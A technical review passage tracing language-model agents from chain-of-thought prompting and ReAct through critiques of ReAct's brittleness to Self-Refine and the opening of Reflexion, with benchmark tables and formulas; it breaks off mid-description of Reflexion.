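# Reasoning-and-acting loops and self-improvement in single language-model agents, from ReAct to 2026

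## Reasoning and acting before ReAct (2020–2022)

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task in steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model writes its reasoning, picks an action such as a web search, receives the result as text, and repeats this process until it stops. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) set out this loop in October 2022. Later researchers added ways for an agent to criticise its own output, try again, keep notes, train on its own attempts and rewrite the program that runs it. How much each addition contributes is disputed, because running the same model more times or switching to a stronger model also raises scores.

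The parts of the loop are older than ReAct. Between 2020 and 2022, some researchers got language models to reason in text while others, working mostly separately, got them to operate browsers and robots.

### Models, prompts and agents

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program picks a token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, so that the same question may get a different answer each time. The prompt is the text that a person or program supplies. The context is all the input the model has when it produces its next output.

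Fine-tuning adapts a model to a new task by continuing its training on examples of the task, usually thousands or more. This changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The alternative is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as several English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence to translate. The model continues the pattern without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights and a context window of 2,048 tokens. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit. On many other tasks, it scored well below fine-tuned models.

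An agent adds an environment. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, at step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It picks the action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in light of the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The context is thus the history of what the agent has seen and done. In a language-model agent, this history is text and the model serves as the policy. A separate program must assemble the text, carry out the chosen action, and return the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and defines such an agent as a model plus a harness. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

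### Reasoning without looking anything up

Early prompts asked for the answer straight away. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added intermediate steps to the worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the paper's version also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 plus 6 is 11. The model then had to answer a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the example with steps it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without further training.

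Their control experiments help to explain the gain. LaMDA, a smaller Google model, solved 6.5% of the same problems with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with written steps. When the prompt called for a row of dots in place of the steps, it solved 6.4%, so extra computation alone did not help. It solved 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation, so the gain depended on writing the steps in words before the answer. A smaller version of LaMDA, with 8 billion weights, got worse with the method, falling from 3.2% to 1.6%.

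Chain-of-thought prompting has no step that catches mistakes, so a false sentence stays in the context and the model builds on it. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's failures and found major errors of understanding or coherence in 54% of the chains and minor errors in the rest. Applying a calculator to the equations afterwards raised PaLM's accuracy only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

One remedy is to ask the same question many times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew $m$ chains of thought at random, threw away the reasoning and took a majority vote over the final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$:

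$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

The sum counts how many chains ended in answer $a$, and the method returns the answer with the highest count. With 40 chains, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain came from more attempts by the same model, without outside information. Any more elaborate loop has to beat this kind of result with the same compute.

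The vote works because wrong answers tend to scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. If its errors spread over many different values, the right answer still gets the most votes. But if 40% of the chains make the same mistake, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. The method also needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays, where no two good answers are identical.

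Neither method gives the model facts it lacks. Yao and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning a "static black box", cut off from the outside world. If the model produces a wrong date, its later reasoning can build on that date, and forty samples may all repeat the error.

### Acting with little reasoning

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details. It had to reply with one command from a short list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back or finish. Any other text counted as an invalid action and used up one of at most 100 steps. The model therefore had nowhere to write down a plan, and since every step began with a fresh context, the summary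 was its only memory.

GPT-3 had not been trained on the format of the commands, so the researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons of pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit, where the questions came from, 69% of the time.

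Another comparison in the same work suggests that retries help. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers, as chosen by a reward model, to a single answer from the same fine-tuned model 68% of the time. When the fine-tuned model was instead trained further by reinforcement learning against that reward model, judges preferred its answers to the same baseline only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts let the system visit more websites and then judge what it found with hindsight. However, the model sometimes quoted unreliable pages. For example, when asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

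SayCan put a language model in charge of a kitchen robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, began from the problem that a model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. So the model did not write its own plan. It scored a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and the system chose the skill $\pi$ with the highest product

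$$p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi) \times p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

The first factor comes from a separately trained value function, which estimates the chance of completing the skill from the robot's current state $s$. The second comes from the language model and is the probability that the skill's description $\ell_\pi$ is the next step for instruction $i$. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view, so the chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. It then adds that skill to the list of steps taken and scores the options again.

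On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. The planning rate fell to 67% without the value functions, which ground the model in the robot's abilities, and to 70% when FLAN, a weaker language model, replaced PaLM. Grounding and the better model therefore improved planning by about the same amount.

SayCan's value functions used the robot's current state, but the system had no way to describe a failure, such as a missed grasp, to the language model in text. Ahn and colleagues tried a variant in which the model wrote a one-sentence explanation before the plan, but nothing more once the robot started moving. The explanation helped with requests such as one for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine.

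*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), from a closely related Google team, added the missing feedback without changing the language model's weights. After each step, the system wrote into the prompt whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were in the scene. Across 120 kitchen trials, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding the list of objects raised it to 60.4%. The difference was greatest when people deliberately made skills fail. On drawer tasks under these conditions, SayCan never succeeded, while the version with feedback succeeded 44.4% of the time. The samples are small, and a person supplied the object descriptions in the kitchen, so the figures reflect the value of accurate observations more than what a robot could have done alone. Some failures remained because the model proposed skills with objects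 that were not there, despite the feedback.

Inner Monologue could change its plan in response to feedback. When a person said a block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one. However, most of the added text came from detectors and people. The model mainly contributed the next skill, along with a short statement of the goal in some tabletop tasks. Yao and colleagues described this as "a limited form of verbal reasoning" and later tested ReAct against a prompt in the same style. They objected that earlier acting systems did not use the model to reason about high-level goals or to keep a working memory. An agent needs such a memory when a search finds nothing, so that it can note that the spelling may be wrong or that another page is more likely to help.

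### What retries alone can do

Comparing such systems requires a way to count attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, ten attempts all fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. The system therefore solves the task at least once 89% of the time, even though it learns nothing between attempts.

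Real sets of tasks mix easy and hard ones, and there the formula misleads if one feeds it the average success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 small Python problems, with unit tests (short programs that check the output) to decide what counted as correct. They gave three problems as examples, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula, applied to each problem separately, gives:

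| Problem | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Middling | 17% | 84% | over 99% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

A calculation from the 36% average would have predicted 99% after ten attempts. Codex shows the same gap over the whole set. It solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt, from which the formula would predict 97% with ten. The actual figure, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists, was 46.8%, and a hundred attempts brought it to just over 70%. To measure pass@k properly, Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and averaged

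$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the 200 contain no correct one.

Pass@k also assumes that a verifier, which may be a test suite, a checker, a person or another model, can identify the correct attempt. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests picked the sample, but 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen. Most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on the tests. An agent that retries five times with test results should therefore be compared with five independent attempts that use the same tests, because a single attempt is too weak a baseline.

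### What a loop can change

Self-improvement, in the sense that applies to these agents, is a change that the agent makes from its own experience and that raises its later performance. A loop can make such a change in four places:

- The current answer. The agent revises a draft or tries again after an error. The change lasts until the task ends.
- Stored notes. The agent saves a lesson, a fact or a piece of working code outside the model. The note lasts as long as the store does, but it has an effect only when the harness puts it back into the context.
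- The weights. Training on the agent's own trajectories, for instance on reasoning that led to correct answers, alters the model itself. The change affects every later use of that model, including tasks that have nothing to do with the training, until someone trains or replaces it again.
- The harness. The agent edits its prompts, tools or stopping rules. The edit applies to every later run of that program and can outlast the model, because a new model can run in the same harness.

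## ReAct: thoughts written between actions (2022)

ReAct, by Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google, lets the model write free text between its actions within a single attempt at a task. This text stays in the context until the task ends. Nothing carries over to the next task, and the model's weights stay the same.

### What a thought does

An agent normally picks from a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a drawer. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set to

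$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. They called an action from $\mathcal{L}$ a thought. After an ordinary action $a_t$, the environment returns an observation and the context becomes $(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ has no effect on the environment and gets no observation back, so the context grows only by the thought itself:

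$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

A thought therefore brings in no new facts. It can still help, because the next action depends on the context and may be hard to work out from a long history all at once. In one example from the paper, an agent that could only act gathered information in three steps and then gave a wrong answer, because the question required reasoning over everything it had read. A thought can split a goal into parts, pick out the useful sentence in an observation, recall common knowledge, keep track of progress or revise a failed plan.

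*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) generalizes this idea. It adds thought states and thought actions to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. In this model, choosing a thought is equivalent to improving the policy by one step before continuing to act. The paper also proves that whether trial-and-error learning leads an agent to think depends on the policy it starts with. Yao and colleagues had made the related point that, because $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, an agent can hardly learn from scratch which thoughts are useful, so it needs a model with extensive prior knowledge of language.

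ReAct prompted PaLM with one to six worked examples, each a complete record of a person solving a similar task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. In the household game, a thought was a command that began with "think:", and the program replied "OK."

How often the agent should think depends on the task. For question answering, the examples put a thought before every action, which Yao and colleagues called dense thoughts. A household task may take more than 50 actions, most of them routine, so its examples had sparse thoughts where the agent had to make a decision, and the model chose when to write one.

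### Answering questions with Wikipedia

Two of the four tests were about facts. HotpotQA asks questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. FEVER asks the agent to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information. The agent saw only the question or claim and had three actions. Search returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. Lookup returned the next sentence containing a given phrase on that page, and finish submitted the answer. Yao and colleagues chose these simple tools over better ones so that the model had to reason about what to look for.

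One of the six worked examples for HotpotQA concerns the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. The trajectory runs as follows:

1. The opening thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation. The search returns a sentence about mountain building in Colorado.
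2. The next thought notes that the text does not mention the eastern sector. A lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence saying that it extends into the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name refers to two different regions.
4. The following thought corrects the search to "High Plains (United States)", and that page gives elevations from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
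5. The last thought states that this answers the question, and the finish action submits it.

The example shows the model what to do when a page lacks the needed fact or a title is ambiguous. The search in step 3 also depends on the observation in step 2, so a model could not have planned it in advance unless it already knew the answer.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues removed parts of the same examples. Without the thoughts, they had a prompt for acting only. Without the actions and observations, they had a chain-of-thought prompt, and without either they had a prompt that asked for the answer straight away. They also ran the self-consistency vote with 21 chains. These are the percentages that PaLM got right:

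| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best trained systems at the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, PaLM scored lower with ReAct than with chain-of-thought prompting or even a prompt that asked for an answer with no reasoning. Both of those prompts relied on the model's memory, while ReAct let it search Wikipedia. A vote over 21 chains of thought scored six points higher than ReAct.

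ReAct did better on FEVER, where a false claim may differ from the truth in one detail. One claim stated that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain of thought alone, the model accepted the date. The acting-only agent searched for the film but still answered that the claim was supported. The ReAct agent wrote that the page gave 2007 and rejected the claim. Even so, adding thoughts to acting raised the score by only about two points on each test, and the majority vote over chains of thought came within half a point of ReAct on FEVER.

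Differences of this size may depend on which questions are in the test. According to *ReAct Prompting*, the code page that accompanies the paper, the PaLM agent scored 29.4% on HotpotQA and 62.2% on FEVER in random samples of 500 items. The HotpotQA score is two points above the agent's score in the paper's main table and equals the chain-of-thought score there. The evidence rules out a large advantage for ReAct on HotpotQA but does not clearly favour either method.

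The best results came from combining ReAct with the vote among chains of thought. In one version, ReAct ran first, and the system used the vote if ReAct gave no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, the vote ran first, and the system switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the chains agreed, a sign that the model was unsure. Both combinations needed only three to five chains to match the plain vote with 21. With the full 21, the better combination beat the plain vote by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. These gains are a fairer measure of what looking things up contributed than the comparison with a single chain of thought.

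### How the two methods failed

To find out why ReAct fell behind chain of thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 50 trajectories with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% of chain of thought's. Unhelpful searches accounted for another 23% of ReAct's failures. The remaining failures, just under 30% for each method, were correct answers that did not match the expected wording, such as "Israeli" where the label was "Israel-American".

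ReAct still hallucinated sometimes. Of its correct answers, 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought. One question asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The agent instead found a district of Venice and a 2013 film, concluded that San Marco came first, and was marked correct.

In one kind of reasoning error specific to ReAct, the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions, received the same observations and never left the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was their decoding method, which always picked the most likely next token. Each repetition may also make the next one more likely, because it adds another copy of the pattern to the context. Extra steps seldom turned a failing run into a correct one, and only 0.84% of the HotpotQA trajectories that ended in a correct answer took seven steps.

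So the lookups mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. An agent that depends on its observations invents less, but an empty search can disrupt its reasoning, and the fixed sequence of thought, action and observation limits how it can reason. Later agents had better search tools and longer contexts, which help with failed searches. Getting stuck in a loop is harder to fix because the agent has to notice that it is stuck.

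### Household tasks and shopping

ReAct's larger gains came on tasks that consist mainly of actions. One of these is ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, with six types of task, such as heating an object or placing two objects somewhere. A game can have more than 50 locations, and the agent sees what is in a location only when it gets there.

In one game, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The ReAct agent first wrote a plan: find a knife, take it, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop. It then listed the places where a knife might be, which included nearly everything in the room, and searched them in order, finding a knife in the eleventh. After picking it up, the agent wrote that it had to go to the sink. It went there, cleaned the knife and put it down.

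The acting-only agent found the knife much faster, in the second place it visited. It then went to another countertop and tried to clean the knife with the sink from there, but got the message that nothing happened. It moved to a third countertop, tried to take a second knife, failed, and repeated the same commands in the same places until the run ended. The ReAct agent's thoughts had helped little with the search, but its short note about going to the sink kept it from trying to clean the knife elsewhere.

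Yao and colleagues annotated three example trajectories for each type of task and built six two-example prompts from them. On 134 new games, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% and the best acting-only prompt 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories per task type, solved 37% in its best run. Earlier researchers had gotten much better results than BUTLER's by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on 3,553 games, but Yao and colleagues left it out because it had trained on all the task types together.

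"Best" here means the highest-scoring of the six prompts, not the best of six attempts at each game. ReAct averaged 57% over the six prompts, and its average relative gain over acting only was 62%. Its worst prompt scored 48%, still higher than every acting-only prompt. However, the choice of examples changed ReAct's score by up to 23 points, nearly as much as the 26-point gap between the two methods' best prompts. The model mattered less in this case. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions solved 78.4% of the games with PaLM's best prompt.

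WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request. With one worked example, ReAct bought a fully suitable item for 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for an agent that only acted, 29.1% for an agent trained on human demonstrations and 59.6% for human experts. One typical request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The acting-only agent bought the first result, an $85 box of strawberry banana crisps. The ReAct agent compared three results, rejected two and ordered the right flavour and size from the third. In its last thought, however, the agent approved a pack of six, but after choosing the flavour it correctly selected the pack of sixteen. This mismatch was an early hint that written thoughts may not show a model's real reasons, a problem that later research took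 up.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether any text between actions would work as well. They rewrote the ALFWorld examples in the style of Inner Monologue, an earlier robot system, so that the thoughts only restated the goal or the current step. The examples had such a thought before nearly every action, but none that noted a completed step, worked out the next one or suggested where an object might be. With the best prompt of this kind, the agent solved 53% of games, compared with 71% for ReAct. In the knife game, it wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up the dirty one, put it on the countertop without cleaning it and then kept trying to put it down again.

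Both versions received the same observations from the game, so the 18-point difference reflects the thoughts. But the experiment changed both how often the agent wrote thoughts and what it wrote in them. On cleaning tasks, the restricted version did better, 68% to 58%. The experiment also didn't test the original Inner Monologue, whose feedback came from detectors and people.

A small demonstration gives more direct evidence that thoughts influence actions. In a game the agent had failed, a person deleted one false sentence from a thought and added hints to a later one. The agent then acted differently and completed the task.

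### Moving, replacing and removing the thoughts

The results so far came from one or two models and from worked examples that closely matched the task. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested how much each condition mattered. They ran the ALFWorld games with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, changing only the worked examples in the prompt.

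Some of the changes were to the thoughts. One prompt gathered all of them into a single thought at the start of each example, and another did this and also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases such as "the object". A placebo prompt replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." A fourth reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. Two more inserted failed actions into the examples, one with no thoughts and one with thoughts that explained only the failures.

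Other changes concerned how closely the examples matched the task. In these versions, the examples used synonyms for objects and places, had different goal locations and some pointless repeated steps, or went straight to the object by the shortest route. The remaining prompts contained one example of each of the six task types, swapped one of the two usual examples for an example of another task type, or swapped both. The success rates, in percent, were:

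| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| All thoughts first, names removed | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions, no thoughts | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
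| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different goals, repeated steps | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| One example of each task type | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of two from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

All three OpenAI models did better with the thoughts at the start than between actions. Placebo thoughts did about as well as real ones for two of the models and better for GPT-4. When both examples came from another type of task, every model fell below 7%. Verma and colleagues concluded that the thoughts were not the source of ReAct's success. They believed the models were copying from examples that resembled the task, which they called approximate retrieval.

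Their longer version of the study, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added an acting-only prompt. Two models did better with it than with ReAct, the reverse of the 2022 result. A later release of GPT-4 solved 70.0% of games by acting alone and 26.7% with ReAct, while GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 34.3% by acting alone and 27.6% with ReAct.

The same paper includes a trajectory that suggests how thoughts can do harm. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It reached the first shelf with the pencil, but wrote that the shelf was empty, so it needed another one. The second shelf had a mug on it, so the agent wrote that it needed an empty shelf. It continued like this until it failed. When it wrote a single plan at the start instead, it completed the task. Each new thought gave the agent a chance to invent a requirement, which then stayed in the context and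 shaped its later actions.

### What the criticism establishes

Claude 3 Opus showed the opposite pattern. Out of 60 games, it solved 34 (56.6%) with ReAct, 30 (50%) with the thoughts first and 18 (30%) with placebo thoughts. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much. The drop with placebo thoughts is much larger than chance would normally produce, and it would be hard to explain if the content of the thoughts made no difference.

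Bhambri and colleagues found that Claude solved 43.3% of games by acting alone, 13 points below ReAct. Yet it solved 53.3% in the version with failed actions and no thoughts, almost the same as with ReAct. Useless thoughts therefore hurt this model badly, but the benefit of good thoughts over none is uncertain with so few games. Claude also received an extra instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else, because no Claude model solved any game without it. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success to 1%. This makes it unsafe to compare the table's columns with each other, although each model's own results remain comparable.

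Some of the evidence on similar examples is strong, but the synonym test was flawed because the program that substituted the words also changed letters inside other words. It replaced "pen" within "open" and "pot" within "potatoes", so the examples taught the model to type "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" and called potatoes "saucepanatoes". GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall to 1.6% may be due to these nonsense commands as much as to the synonyms.

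The collapse when both examples came from a different type of task has another possible explanation. Cleaning tasks, for example, were paired with two examples of cooling. The prompt had no list of valid commands, so the model had never seen how to phrase the command for cleaning. A person who understood the task perfectly might fail too. This explanation fits the result for the prompt with one example of each task type, which contained one relevant example and five irrelevant ones and did about as well as standard ReAct.

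A separate test avoids this objection. Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two objects there. The examples contained every command it needed, and it only had to do the same thing twice, but its success fell from 52% to 9%. That supports their claim that the model followed the examples too literally to extend them. The weakness also appears outside ReAct. With all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type.

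The newer version's WebShop results add little because all the methods scored below 10%, far below the 40% of 2022, which leaves almost no room for differences between them. Bhambri and colleagues attribute the drop to a random choice of requests that no longer resembled the example. In ALFWorld, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored zero with every prompt because it wrote justifications around its commands and the program could not read its output. This was a mismatch between the model and the program, and a more tolerant program might have prevented it.

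For prompted agents, the study shows that ReAct's advantage over acting alone varied by model. On the same game, with mostly the same examples, it was large for PaLM, doubtful for Claude 3 Opus and negative for GPT-4. A ReAct agent's score is little evidence of whether the thoughts helped unless it is compared with an acting-only agent's score, and changing the examples can affect the score more than adding or removing the thoughts.

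Verma and colleagues did not test agents trained on trajectories. Their models had frozen weights and had to pick up the format from two examples, whereas a trained agent has already seen thousands. Yao and colleagues had found early evidence that training matters. On smaller PaLM models, ReAct went from the worst of four methods to the best after fine-tuning. Later researchers tested reasoning between tool calls in models trained for it. A trained agent may still depend on how similar a task is to those in its training data, rather than to two examples in a prompt.

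The format has outlasted the prompts of 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls ReAct the dominant way of prompting agents that use tools, and its typical prompt lists the tools, the required format and rules such as always thinking before acting. *DeReAct (2026)* compares a more elaborate agent with a ReAct baseline, which uses the same written instructions for general research questions and for repairing software. Because such prompts describe the format, nobody has to write new examples for each type of task. The baseline's instructions also require exactly one thought and one action at a time and forbid planning several steps ahead. This rules out an opening plan like the one in the Colorado example, although the OpenAI models in the 2024 study did better with such a plan than with thoughts between actions.

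## Criticise and retry: Reflexion, Self-Refine and tree search (2023)

A ReAct agent makes one attempt at a task and keeps nothing from it. In 2023, several research groups built harnesses that use a weak or failed attempt to improve the next one, without changing the model's weights. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own draft and revises it. Reflexion retries a failed task with a written lesson from the failed attempt in the model's context. Tree of Thoughts and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) try several next steps and continue from the most promising ones.

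### Self-Refine: revising a draft

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, gave a single model $\mathcal{M}$ three prompts: one for writing a draft, one for criticising it and one for revising it. With $x$ as the task and $\|$ as the joining of two pieces of text, the method runs as follows:

1. The model writes a first draft, $y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$.
2. The same model comments on the current draft, $fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$.
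3. The loop stops if the comments contain a signal that the draft is good enough, or after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments.
4. Otherwise the model revises the draft with all earlier drafts and comments in its context, and the loop returns to step 2:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t).$$

In one Self-Refine example, the draft is a short program that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. The model comments that this is slow because it uses brute force, and suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$ instead. The revised program computes the formula in one line. The examples in the feedback prompt encourage comments like this, which point to a particular part of the draft and propose a concrete change.

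Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. The model had to reverse the sentiment of a review, reply in a conversation, speed up Python programs, make code more readable, solve the GSM8K mathematics problems, invent acronyms, and write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. The table shows the scores before and after refinement:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
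| Sentiment reversal | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Faster code | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Readable code | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Required words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

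The average gain was about 20 points, but the rows measure different things. For mathematics, the score is the share of problems solved. For conversation, GPT-4 chose between the draft and the revision, and the score is the share of comparisons each one won, so each pair of figures adds up to 100. The 49-point gain for GPT-4 therefore means that the judge picked the revision three times out of four, compared with about half the time for a revision no better than the draft. The researchers also compared pairs of replies themselves, without knowing which was which. They preferred the revision in 48% of cases and the draft in 20%, and had no preference in the rest.

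Refinement did almost nothing for mathematics because the model rarely detected its mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside signal identified the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 improved from 64.1% to 68.9%, but GPT-4 still gained less than a point. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that revising without new information behaves like generating the answer again. Other researchers objected that some of the original first-draft prompts were weak, which left room for easy gains.

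The content of the feedback mattered more for sentiment reversal than for code speed. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and zero when it revised without any comments. On code speed, the same three conditions gave 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the score for including the required words rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

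Madaan and colleagues tested whether writing several drafts would work as well as refining one. They had ChatGPT write four independent outputs and compared them with one refined output. Human judges preferred the refined output to all four. This is good evidence that revision has a benefit beyond that of extra sampling when quality is a matter of taste, but it doesn't settle the question for tasks with a right answer.

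The method also needs a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, often could not write feedback in the required format and sometimes repeated its draft. When ChatGPT criticised and revised Vicuna's mathematics solutions, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. ChatGPT alone solved 74.8%, so using it from the start would have worked far better.

### Reflexion: restarting with a written lesson

Self-Refine edits an output, but an agent that has spent thirty actions in the wrong rooms has no draft to edit. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the agent start over with an explanation of what went wrong. Their system has three parts, which can all be the same model with different prompts:

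1. The actor attempts the task, for instance as a ReAct agent, and produces a trajectory $\tau_t$.
2. The evaluator gives the trajectory a score $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$, often just success or failure. It may be a model, a simple rule or a set of tests.
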